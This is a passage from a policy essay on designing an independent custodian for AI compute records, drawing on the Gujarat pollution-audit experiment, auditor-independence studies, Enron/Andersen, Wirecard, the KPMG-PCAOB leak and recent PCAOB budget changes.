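An organisation with state-actor status can keep operating. NCMEC has handled well over 100 million reports since *Ackerman*. In practice, the status means that certain searches need a warrant or another recognised justification. If officials skipped that step, a defendant can ask a court to exclude the evidence from trial.

Defendants rarely get the evidence excluded. Ackerman won his argument about NCMEC in 2016, but the Tenth Circuit upheld his conviction in 2020 because NCMEC had acted in good faith. In Johnson's case, a detective opened three or four videos before anyone sought a warrant. A prosecutor then told him to apply for one, and a magistrate judge told him he did not need it. The D.C. Circuit assumed the judge was wrong but let the evidence in because the detective had reasonably relied on the judge. In *Lowers*, the Fourth Circuit found the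 search illegal but admitted the later evidence because it surfaced months afterwards and through several intervening events (opinion on FindLaw).

Suppression would help most compute customers even less. It matters mainly in criminal trials, whereas a company whose records leaked would worry more about its trade secrets or losing an export licence. A suit for damages would also be difficult, because in 2001 the Supreme Court refused to let people sue private corporations directly under the Constitution for acts done for the federal government. A customer could ask a judge to order the custodian to stop, but only after finding out about the release.

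Some people would still welcome government status for the custodian as a safeguard. Without it, an agency could use the custodian to conduct searches that would be illegal for the agency itself, and courts would have no constitutional ground to intervene. This argument is strong for level 4 content, reasonable for telemetry, and weak for names and usage totals, which probably have no Fourth Amendment protection no matter who collects them.

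The opposing view is that making the custodian legally part of the government defeats its purpose of keeping the records out of government hands. A foreign customer might see little difference between such a body and the Commerce Department. Government status could also make it easier for agencies to share records. In *Jabara v. Webster* (1982), the Sixth Circuit held that the FBI did not need a warrant to get summaries of a man's overseas messages from the National Security Agency, because the NSA already had them lawfully. If a court treated the custodian as another government body, an intelligence agency could make the same argument about the custodian's records.

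Both views have some merit, but the record holder's willingness to refuse may matter more than its legal status. In *Chatrie*, as Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson pointed out, the police first sought wider location data and account details for all 19 devices that Google had found near the bank, which the warrant would have allowed. They cut their request to nine devices only because Google insisted. Google has since moved Location History onto users' devices and told the Court that it can no longer answer such warrants. Google, a private company, had no duty under the Fourth Amendment to insist on the smaller request or to move the data.

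## Experiments and statistical studies on auditor independence

Google was probably helped in bargaining with the police over location data by not depending on them for money. Most auditors are in a weaker position, because the company they check also hires and pays them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when somebody else hires and pays the auditors. Their two-year field experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat is probably the best available evidence on how to keep a private checker honest.

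### The experiment in Gujarat

In 1995 farmers took the Gujarat government to court over factory waste in an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). The state's High Court then made the most polluting plants submit yearly audits. An auditor spent about a day at the plant in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The scheme had strong safeguards on paper, since auditors needed a new certificate every two years and could lose it for a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years running.

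Regulators, auditors and plants nevertheless told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were presumably skipping measurements and making up the numbers.

The sample consisted of all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed four things:

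1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, on unannounced visits that usually took place within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not the dates.
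4. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants served as the control group and kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured some of these plants without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare the auditor's report with an independent reading in both groups.

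Under the old system, auditors reported almost 85% of readings as within the legal limit, but only 56% of the re-checks were. About 29% of all readings were falsely reported as compliant. Many of these false readings were just under the limit. For soot and dust from boilers, 73% of the auditors' figures fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. If this cluster came from plants cleaning up only as much as the law required, the re-checks would have shown it too.

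The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 80%, but 39% of the soot and dust figures in the reformed group still fell in that suspicious band, compared with 14% of the re-checks.

The plants also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, average pollution in the reformed group was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the control group, a fall of 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty control plants, and shrinks to about 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped, although Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to think those readings were real. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the regulator rarely imposed severe penalties for smaller violations. It threatened closure or cut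 off utilities in over 70% of its actions against plants at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of those against plants less than 50% over it. Better information changed behaviour only where a penalty was likely, and there is no reason to expect AI developers to be different.

### The same auditor under two sets of rules

One objection is that the reformed scheme may have attracted better auditors. It paid well, and more firms applied than it could use. If honest firms were more likely to apply, the reports would have improved even if the rules changed no one's conduct.

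Duflo and colleagues could check this because some audit firms worked in both groups at once: 9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second. Within the same firm, readings from reformed plants were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance than readings from the other plants, slightly more than the 15-point difference across the whole sample.

This also makes it unlikely that auditors did better work simply because extra income gave them the means, or because researchers were watching. In either case, their reports on control plants should have improved as well. The result is weaker when the test compares each report with its own re-check, because few plants had both. The within-firm difference is still sizeable in that test, but it is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

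For a compute custodian, this is a reason to put less effort into finding people of exceptional integrity and more into setting the terms they work under. Gujarat's auditors already had qualifications, certificates and a code of rules, and many still filed false reports until the terms changed.

### Which of the four changes worked?

The experiment cannot separate the effects of the individual changes, because every reformed plant got all of them. With only 473 plants, separate groups for each change would have been too small to give clear results. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other. Without random assignment, a plant can still shop for a lenient auditor, even one paid from a central pool. Without re-checks, an auditor can take the higher fee and keep inventing readings. And if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring, even an assigned auditor has to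 skimp on it.

At the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group. It had been falling until then, so the bonus probably had an effect of its own. But everyone in the reformed group got the bonus at the same time, so something else that changed at the turn of the year could explain the jump. There is also tentative evidence that re-checks improved accuracy, because audit firms that had recently had an unexpected re-check at a control plant then reported more accurately on control plants.

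Higher pay alone seems the least likely explanation. The researchers estimated that honest work cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant than the old practice, but the new fee was only about 21,000 rupees higher than the old price.

A second experiment, run alongside the first, tested the effect of more frequent government inspections. The team's evaluation report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), gives preliminary results. Retired staff of the regulator carried out extra inspections, roughly doubling the number from two a year to four. Inspected plants received more citations, but their pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers think this is because several steps lie between an inspection and a punishment. More inspections are therefore not always worth paying for, at least if they mostly produce paperwork.

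The researchers estimated that the audit reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but they warned that both figures rest on strong assumptions.

### What Gujarat kept

The regulator's leadership approved the changes in 2012, but the audit scheme came from a court order, so the court also had to consent, which it did in 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither plants nor officials can pick them, and plants pay a fixed fee. In April 2020 the regulator was still allotting auditors "through randomization", according to Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020).

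Gujarat did not keep the re-checks. J-PAL's press release *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* announced that auditors would "have their work double-checked for accuracy". Four years later, 3ie found that officials were still reviewing the reports themselves and that nobody was re-measuring on site. A former official said the regulator had adopted the practicable suggestions and kept the rest for later. 3ie mentions a shortage of staff or money and the influence of existing auditors as possible reasons. The 80% figure therefore comes from a stricter scheme than the one Gujarat adopted.

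Random assignment is cheap once the software exists, but re-checks need money and willing officials every year. To make re-checks last, the founder of a compute custodian would have to write them and their budget into the statute.

Regulators in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, studied Gujarat's model but changed nothing. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national audit rules that include random assignment of auditors. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. One clause also lets auditors take on work assigned by a project's owner, which is in tension with random assignment. A news report, *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026), describes the audits as mandatory for industry.

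The national rules make auditors less dependent on the companies partly by giving the government more control over them, including the power to issue binding directions to any auditor. If an auditor and an official disagree about a plant, the official's report is final. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* objects that this makes the private audits purely advisory, and favors having regulators review a random sample instead. Giving an official the final decision may be a reasonable safeguard when auditing a factory's wastewater, but it would be a serious flaw for a custodian that is supposed to resist security agencies as well as industry.

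### Evidence from other markets

Statistical studies of other markets give some evidence about the parts of the reform that the Gujarat experiment could not separate. None of them is randomised, so the companies they compare may differ in ways the data do not show.

Where the law limits price competition but customers choose the tester, vehicle testing stations can compete by being lenient. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce, Toffel and colleagues analysed 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 stations in New York State. Stations with more competitors nearby had higher pass rates and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. A compute custodian with a standard fee would have the same incentive to be lenient if providers could choose a rival instead.

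*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) covers nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions in suppliers' factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer, when a member of the audit team had audited the factory before, and when the team had less training or experience. Repeat visits may have turned up fewer violations because the factories had really improved, and suppliers who volunteer to pay may have less to hide. Still, the finding on repeat visits is a problem for auditing compute, where an auditor might need a year to learn how a provider's systems work.

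Credit ratings offer a cleaner comparison, because two agencies often rate the same company. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared an agency that charged the companies it rated with one that charged investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the first agency plausibly had more business at stake. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), Jiang, Stanford and Xie found that Moody's gave higher ratings than Standard & Poor's in the early 1970s, when Moody's already charged bond issuers and Standard & Poor's still charged investors. After Standard & Poor's also began to charge issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. This evidence is fairly persuasive because the bonds were the same and only the source of the money changed, although one agency's switch could coincide with other changes in the market.

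A custodian paid by the users of its records would be the equivalent of a rating agency paid by investors. Investors mostly want ratings to be right, but some users of compute records would be government agencies that want to see more than they are entitled to. Having users pay could therefore replace one conflict of interest with another.

### Bias that the auditor does not notice

The earlier calculation for the paid custodian assumed that both the custodian and the provider know the utilisation figure is too low. Laboratory research suggests that this is often wrong. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) found that affiliation with an interested party swayed people's judgments even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Participants' public statements were consistent with their private judgments, which suggests that they believed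 their own biased assessments. An earlier article by Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006), calls this process "moral seduction" and uses it to explain why professionals are often unaware of how compromised they have become.

If that is right, a larger fine may not help much, since people who think they are telling the truth do not expect to pay it. The Gujarat results look more encouraging because auditors there did respond to incentives, but they are compatible with the laboratory findings. An auditor who writes down a reading without taking a sample knows he is fabricating it, whereas the laboratory studies concern judgments that a person can bias without noticing. Laboratory subjects also lack a working auditor's professional training and fear of lawsuits, so the size of the bias may be different in real audits.

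A compute custodian would have little room for honest mistakes when reading a power meter, but a lot when interpreting a traffic pattern or a provider's explanation for a gap in the logs. A second analyst who has never met the provider and doesn't know the first analyst's conclusion would probably help with these interpretations.

### Re-checks when the client still pays

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its inspections come close to a test of re-checking alone, which was one part of the Gujarat package. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but the PCAOB re-checks the auditors' work, usually by examining the files of selected past audits, and can fine or bar them.

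*Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares foreign companies on American exchanges whose auditors could expect a PCAOB inspection with those whose auditors could not, because some governments, including China's, refused to let the inspectors in. Auditors subject to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The main objection is that countries that keep inspectors out may differ from the rest in other ways that affect audits.

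In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, DeFond and Lennox (2017) used differences between US audit firms, and between years, in how often inspectors had found fault with audits of clients' financial controls. Firms whose audits were faulted more often went on to issue more adverse opinions on such controls and charged higher fees, presumably because they did more work. Adverse opinions also rose among clients whose accounts turned out to be wrong, so at least some of the increase was warranted and did not simply reflect criticised auditors becoming harsher towards everyone to protect themselves.

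Investors seem to trust a company's earnings figures more when its auditor is subject to inspection by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator. Inspections reached different companies at different times, depending on their auditor and the end of their financial year. Using these differences in timing, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett found in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020) that share prices responded more strongly to a company's earnings news once its auditor came under PCAOB inspection. Other accounting reforms took effect in the same years, though the staggered timing helps to separate their effects from those of inspection. The study also measures investors' trust in the figures rather than the figures' accuracy. In *Regulatory Oversight and Auditor Market Share* (2017), Aobdia and Shroff found that auditors outside the United States increased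 their market share by about 4% to 6% after the PCAOB published inspection reports on them.

Together, these studies make it likely that re-checks improve audits even when the client still pays the auditor. The size of the improvement is harder to establish because the studies mostly rely on indirect signs of audit quality. In Gujarat, the colleges could take another sample from the same pipe, whereas an inspector reviewing a company's audit file sees the evidence the auditor chose to keep and can rarely establish the company's true profit.

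### What would a re-check of a compute record be?

A factory goes on polluting after the auditor leaves, so a second visit ten days later measures roughly the same thing. If a custodian accepts a figure of 40% utilisation for a training run and an overseer doubts it three months later, the overseer cannot repeat the measurement, because the run has ended and the chips are doing something else.

One solution is to re-check while the run is still going. For the hypothetical customer with 20,000 chips, an engineer from a different firm could arrive unannounced on one of the 90 days and take separate readings of power draw and network traffic. Plant operators in Gujarat knew the dates of their ordinary audits and could run their filters harder on those days. Faking low use would cost an AI developer far more than running the filters harder cost the plants. At two dollars per chip-hour, idling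 20,000 chips for a day wastes about $960,000. The custodian would have to know that a run had begun, so reports would be due at the start of each run as well as at the end.

Power readings also have limits, because a chip waiting for data can still draw a good deal of electricity. A meter is therefore better for showing that the machines were busy than for showing whether they ran at 40% of full speed or at 64%, the level at which the invented customer would have crossed the threshold.

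After the run, the overseer could repeat one of its 2,160 hours, and should pick that hour at random. The repeat would take 20,000 chip-hours, or about $40,000, and would show how fast the customer's program runs on those machines. This is the closest equivalent to a second sample from the pipe, and is similar to what Cankaya proposes for treaties. But the overseer would need the customer's code, data and a saved copy of the half-trained model, all of which are level 4 material. The repeat would therefore have to happen on isolated machines, and probably only when cheaper checks had already raised a doubt.

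The cheapest way to re-check a custodian's figure after a run is to compare it with stored logs, paid invoices and the electricity company's data. In one respect this works better than the re-checks in Gujarat. A finished run has one true total, so one clear mismatch would be enough to justify an investigation. Pollution varies from day to day, so in Gujarat a mismatch between two readings proved little about any single report, and the researchers had to average over many.

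An overseer could also test the provider with a job whose size it already knows. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012) in which the person in charge secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. They considered re-checks a good substitute in Gujarat, but Rahman's idea may be more practical for compute. The overseer could rent 500 chips through an ordinary company for two days, at a cost of about $48,000, run a program that performs a known number of operations, and check what the provider and the custodian record. This would test the metering without exposing any customer. It would be weaker evidence about very large runs, because a provider that wanted to protect its biggest client could measure everyone else honestly.

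The overseer has to catch enough false reports, whatever method it uses. In the earlier example, a custodian stopped gaining from a false report once the chance of exposure passed 12.5%. A 20% re-check rate like Gujarat's is enough if every re-check finds the lie. If only half of re-checks find it, the chance of exposure falls to 10% and the custodian gains from lying again. The overseer would then have to re-check more than a quarter of reports, which is affordable with a few hundred large runs a year.

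Random assignment would be harder to copy. Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms to draw from, while very few firms could interpret chip telemetry, and some of those would already be selling other services to the cloud companies. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books. Longer assignments would suit compute, but they would also allow some of the familiarity that seems to have made the factory auditors lenient. Paying auditors for accuracy would also be difficult, because an auditor with three or four runs a year produces too few readings for anyone to rank its accuracy against that of other auditors.

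All these studies are about pressure from the company under inspection. None examines a checker that gives a government agency more than the rules allow, so they are evidence only by analogy that better incentives would prevent agency capture. Random assignment might still help against it. If the custodian kept a small pool of outside lawyers with security clearances and drew one at random for each request, an agency could not keep going back to the reviewer who said yes last time. Re-checking a lawyer's decision would also be easier than re-checking a training run, because a second lawyer could read the same request and reply.

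## Audit-firm failures and the record of the PCAOB

A government that wanted a compute custodian quickly would probably hire one of the large accounting firms, which already hold confidential files on thousands of companies. Their past failures are therefore some of the most relevant evidence of how a custodian might fail. After one firm's failure at Enron, Congress created the PCAOB to inspect all such firms. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at another firm obtained the PCAOB's secret inspection plans.

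### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms when its client Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000 Enron had paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, so Andersen stood to lose about twice as much by offending Enron as it would have if it had done only the audit.

In February 2001, senior Andersen staff discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They knew Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, was earning money from a partnership that did business with the company. They decided the risks were manageable and estimated Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year, according to Fox News (2015). Andersen's worldwide revenue was about $9 billion, so the firm could have survived losing Enron. David Duncan, the partner who ran the Enron audit, had much more at stake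 personally.

One of Andersen's most damaging mistakes was an error of judgement, not measurement. Enron wanted to keep losses on its investments out of its accounts, so in 2000 it began setting up four entities, called the Raptors, that promised to cover them. Enron could treat a Raptor as a separate business only if an outsider had put money into it. A partnership that Fastow ran put $30 million into each one, and Andersen accepted this as independent money. A U.S. Senate investigation found that Enron had promised to repay the partnership's $30 million within six months, plus another $10 million. After that, nearly everything a Raptor owned was a claim on Enron's own shares. Enron used the Raptors to hide almost $1 billion of losses in a year, until Andersen changed its mind about the accounting in September 2001.

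A compute auditor would face similar questions. If two companies each rent 10,000 chips from different providers, the auditor would have to decide whether they are separate customers or one customer splitting a training run. An auditor that wants to keep a provider's business could easily convince itself of the answer the provider prefers.

Andersen is better known for destroying documents. In October 2001, one of its partners urged 89 employees at a meeting to follow the firm's policy on discarding old files. If someone sued the day after a routine clear-out, he said, anything of interest would be "gone and irretrievable", according to a court opinion quoted in CCBJ, a magazine for company lawyers. A week later, the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) told Enron that it had opened an inquiry. Andersen's staff then destroyed Enron documents on a large scale until a subpoena arrived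 in November. A committee of the U.S. House of Representatives (2002) acknowledged that Andersen later disclosed the destruction voluntarily.

A jury convicted Andersen of obstruction in June 2002. Greenhouse's *Justices Reject Auditor Verdict in Enron Scandal* reports that the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the verdict in May 2005 because the trial judge's instructions had not required proof that the firm knew its actions were wrong. *Significant Meaninglessness*, an article in the Cato Supreme Court Review, suggests that the conviction rested on an Andersen lawyer's advice to Duncan to alter a memo, not on the shredding. The reversal came too late to save the firm, because its clients had left after prosecutors charged it and its American workforce had shrunk from 28,000 to a small staff.

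Companies may lawfully discard old files routinely, but Andersen's managers pressed staff to follow the firm's policy for doing so just as an investigation was approaching. A compute custodian should also delete old records, but its managers should not control the timing. Software could delete each record on a fixed date unless a court or the overseer has ordered the custodian to keep it.

Andersen's clients could move to four other large firms within months. If a country had only one compute clearinghouse, providers would have nowhere else to send their reports, so the law would have to name a successor to take over the records. Prosecutors might also hesitate to charge a body that nobody could replace. Fines and bans for individual managers would probably be a more credible threat than closure.

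### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. It bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, such as bookkeeping, financial software design and internal audits. The partner who leads an audit must hand it over after five years, but the firm may stay indefinitely. An audit committee of independent directors now hires, pays and oversees the auditor, which managers had often done before.

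The ban on auditors providing other services to their audit clients would be easy to apply to compute. A firm that certifies a cloud company's chip logs should not also build that company's billing software. No published rule of this kind covers the consultants who oversee American chips abroad.

The audit committee would be harder to copy, because it relies on someone inside the client wanting the truth. Shareholders can lose a great deal if a company's reported profits turn out to be false, so the directors who represent them have a reason to hire a strict auditor. But a compute provider's shareholders would often be better off with a lenient one.

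Under the Act, the PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least once every three years. The studies in the previous section suggest that these inspections improve audits. Most of the PCAOB's money comes from a fee on listed companies and brokers, so an audit firm cannot punish it by withholding payment. The fines it collects pay for accounting scholarships, so it does not profit from finding violations. A compute custodian could copy this rule on fines.

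The PCAOB's inspection files are confidential, and people suing a company or its auditor cannot subpoena them. The SEC may see them, and the PCAOB can choose to share them with the Justice Department and certain other authorities if it considers this necessary to protect investors or carry out the Act. This discretion is closer to what a compute custodian needs than NCMEC's duty to forward every report. A similar confidentiality clause would stop a newspaper suing an AI developer from getting the dates of the developer's training runs from the custodian. It could also prevent customers from finding out what the custodian had released about them, unless the law made an exception for a customer's own records.

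Secrecy also disadvantages the public, because the PCAOB never publishes its criticism of a weakness in a firm's quality controls if the firm corrects the weakness within a year.

### Wirecard

Independence rules do little good if an auditor accepts evidence that comes through the client. EY, one of the four remaining large firms, approved the accounts of the German payments company Wirecard for about a decade. In June 2020 it refused to sign the latest set because it could not confirm €1.9 billion supposedly held in trust accounts in the Philippines. Wirecard admitted that the money probably did not exist and filed for insolvency within days. For several years, EY had reportedly relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking the bank supposedly holding the money.

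Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 in 2023 and barred it for two years from taking on new listed companies as audit clients. The regulator's own head had lost his post after admitting that he traded Wirecard shares while his office was looking into EY's audits of the company.

A compute auditor could repeat EY's mistake with electricity data. If the provider forwards the meter readings, it can alter them to match a false report. The auditor should get the readings directly from the electricity company and ask some customers whether they paid the invoices it has seen.

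Journalists and investors had questioned Wirecard's accounts for years, partly by comparing its published figures with what they could find out about its business. Outsiders could not make this comparison with confidential compute records, so a careless auditor might go undetected for even longer.

### The leak from the PCAOB to KPMG

In September 2014 the PCAOB reported that 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it had inspected (46%) were deficient, up from 34% a year earlier. KPMG's leaders wanted better results, and one step they took was to hire Brian Sweet, an associate director on the PCAOB team that inspected the firm. Most of what follows comes from SEC staff allegations in the *Order Instituting Public Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2018).

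Sweet copied PCAOB files to a personal hard drive before he left the PCAOB in April 2015. The files listed the 46 KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect that year, what the inspectors would focus on, and the criteria for choosing audits. The PCAOB had told KPMG about fewer than half of the 46. At lunch on Sweet's first day at KPMG, a senior partner asked him whether a particular bank was due for inspection. Within days, KPMG's head of inspections had the whole list. Sweet's superiors also told him to share what he knew with a consultant who was trying to predict which audits the PCAOB would inspect the following year.

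Cynthia Holder, a friend of Sweet's who was still at the PCAOB, sent him a confidential document in May 2015. About two weeks later she told the PCAOB's ethics staff that she was seeking a job at KPMG and had stopped working on inspections of the firm. But in June she told Sweet that the PCAOB had cancelled one of those inspections, and in August she joined KPMG.

The next source was Jeffrey Wada, a PCAOB inspector who was angry about missing a promotion. He had moved to a team inspecting another firm but could still open the KPMG list in the PCAOB's database. On March 28, 2016, he phoned Holder and read her the names of 12 clients. KPMG had already issued its audit reports on these clients, but its policy gave teams 45 days to finish assembling their files, and these files were still open. Head-office staff went through the working papers for seven of the banks and suggested changes. The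 cover story given to colleagues was that the review covered all 35 banks in a monitoring programme.

In early 2017 Wada sent Holder his CV and then read her a list of 47 companies. When Sweet warned a KPMG partner about a coming inspection, the partner suspected that the firm had confidential information. Her concerns reached KPMG's lawyers, who began an investigation. Sweet and Holder agreed to claim that the list had arrived anonymously in the mail, and Holder deleted her text messages with Wada.

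| Who | Position | Alleged or admitted role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brian Sweet | PCAOB associate director, then KPMG partner | Took the 2015 list and passed on later ones | Pleaded guilty; conviction later thrown out |
| Cynthia Holder | PCAOB inspections leader, then KPMG executive director | Leaked in 2015, then relayed Wada's lists | Pleaded guilty; served eight months; conviction thrown out in 2024 |
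| Jeffrey Wada | PCAOB inspections leader | Leaked the 2016 and 2017 lists | Guilty verdict and nine-month sentence in 2019; charges later dismissed |
| David Middendorf | KPMG's national head of audit quality | Encouraged the use of the lists | Guilty verdict and sentence of a year and a day in 2019; charges later dismissed |
| Thomas Whittle | KPMG's head of inspections | Asked for the 2015 list and spread it | Pleaded guilty; conviction later thrown out |
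| David Britt | Co-leader of KPMG's banking group | Helped to organise the review of files | Pleaded guilty; conviction later thrown out |
| Scott Marcello | KPMG's vice chair of audit | Failed to act after a subordinate told him in 2016 | $100,000 PCAOB fine in 2022, without admitting or denying the findings |
| KPMG | Audit firm | Altered past audit work after receiving the lists | $50 million SEC penalty in 2019; admitted the facts |

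The $50 million penalty also covered cheating on training exams. According to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019), KPMG auditors had shared answers, and some had changed a number in a web link to lower the pass mark. Even so, the penalty was well under 1% of the firm's annual revenue. According to the PCAOB (2022), its fine on Marcello was the largest it had ever imposed on an individual in a settled case.

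The criminal cases failed over whether inspection lists count as property, a question that matters for any custodian. Prosecutors had charged the defendants with wire fraud, which requires a scheme to take money or property. In a July 2023 motion to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (*Motion Information Statement*), they conceded that the lists had only regulatory value and so were not property. Holder had already served her sentence when a judge cleared her in March 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024).

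A compute custodian's customer records might have better protection than its inspection plans, because the Supreme Court has treated a private company's confidential business information as property. The custodian should not have to rely on that distinction, so the law that creates it could make it a crime for current and former staff to disclose any of its confidential information.

Re-checks also lose most of their deterrent effect if the custodian knows the schedule in advance. In the earlier example, a 20% chance of exposure was enough to make a custodian report honestly. But if the custodian knows which 20% of its reports the overseer will re-check, it can be honest in those and lie in the rest with almost no risk.

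The simplest remedy is not to prepare a list in advance that could be stolen. The overseer of a compute custodian could draw reports at random on the morning of each visit, after the custodian has closed its files. The PCAOB had a reason to plan ahead because it selected audits through its own analysis rather than at random. Software could still give riskier reports a higher chance of selection, and those odds would be much less useful if leaked than a list of the selected reports.

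If KPMG had lodged a hash of each working paper with the PCAOB on the day it signed its audit report, the PCAOB could have detected every later edit. The PCAOB has since cut the deadline for completing audit files from 45 days to 14, which leaves less time for tampering but does not rule it out.

Access rules also matter. Wada could still get into the PCAOB's database, which displayed a warning against misuse, although he no longer worked on KPMG. Holder passed on what she heard even after withdrawing from KPMG work. A custodian could automatically cut off an employee's access when they change teams or apply for a job at a provider. This would be less drastic than banning such moves.

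These measures would not stop every leak. The PCAOB had ethics rules and yearly promises to follow them, yet the scheme lasted almost two years and ended because a KPMG partner became suspicious. A custodian should therefore give staff at the companies it oversees a safe way to report what they see.

### A new board and a smaller budget

The PCAOB is largely independent of audit firms but not of the government. The SEC appoints its five members and approves its budget and rules. Since a 2010 Supreme Court ruling, the SEC has also been able to remove members without showing misconduct.

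In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled in June that the provision did not belong in a budget bill, and it was not in the final law. In July the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, resigned at the request of Paul Atkins, the chairman of the SEC.

The SEC then invited applications for all five seats while some members were still serving. CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026) reports that Mark Koziel, who heads the main American accountants' association, called this a clear sign to those members that they would probably not stay. In early 2026 the SEC appointed new people to four of the seats. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor who held senior posts at the firm.

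*SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*, a briefing by the law firm Parker Poe, points out that new administrations have replaced the board before. Members serve staggered terms intended to outlast changes of government, but this offers little protection if the SEC can dismiss them at any time. One new member received a term ending in October 2026, which gave him an early reason to think about reappointment.

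The SEC approved the PCAOB's 2026 budget in January. Soyoung Ho (2026), in *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*, gives the new amounts and the percentage cuts, which are enough to calculate most of the 2025 figures.

| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $399.7 million | $362.1 million | −9.4% |
| Fee on companies and brokers | about $375 million | $306.0 million | −18.4% |
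| Chair's pay | about $673,000 | about $323,000 | −52% |
| Other members' pay | about $547,000 | about $317,000 | −42% |

Atkins had objected to the members' pay since his earlier time at the SEC, when he voted against the PCAOB's 2008 budget. He argues that the SEC's oversight is a crucial check on the PCAOB's considerable authority over audit firms, and that the PCAOB should not overburden businesses. According to Auditor Liability Bulletin's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026), he also said the fee works like a tax on public companies. This is a fair point about any custodian that can charge companies a fee they cannot refuse.

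Christina Ho, an outgoing board member, wanted deeper budget cuts. In the PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget*, she noted that the budget had grown by about 40% between 2022 and 2025, although the PCAOB regularly spent less than it asked for. About 27% of its enforcement orders since 2022 concerned lapses such as missing reports but brought in only 6% of the fines. The number of registered American audit firms had fallen by nearly 25% since 2021, which she blamed on harsh treatment of small firms. She also argued that the PCAOB needed fewer staff because inspectors had been finding fewer deficient audits.

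Her figures on underspending are the strongest part of this case. The fall in registered firms could have other causes, such as mergers and retirements. The argument about deficient audits could even support the opposite conclusion, because the extra inspections may have improved audits.

Critics, including some politicians, say the changes are inconsistent with the PCAOB's job of protecting investors. Parker Poe expects milder inspections and fewer enforcement actions. Audit firms had objected to Williams's proposals, one of which would have given them more responsibility for detecting fraud and other illegal activity, and a former colleague of theirs now chairs the PCAOB. This does not prove capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, because although the firms had a motive and may well benefit, nobody has shown that they brought about the change. The SEC's chairman has also held similar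 views on the PCAOB's pay and planning for almost 20 years.

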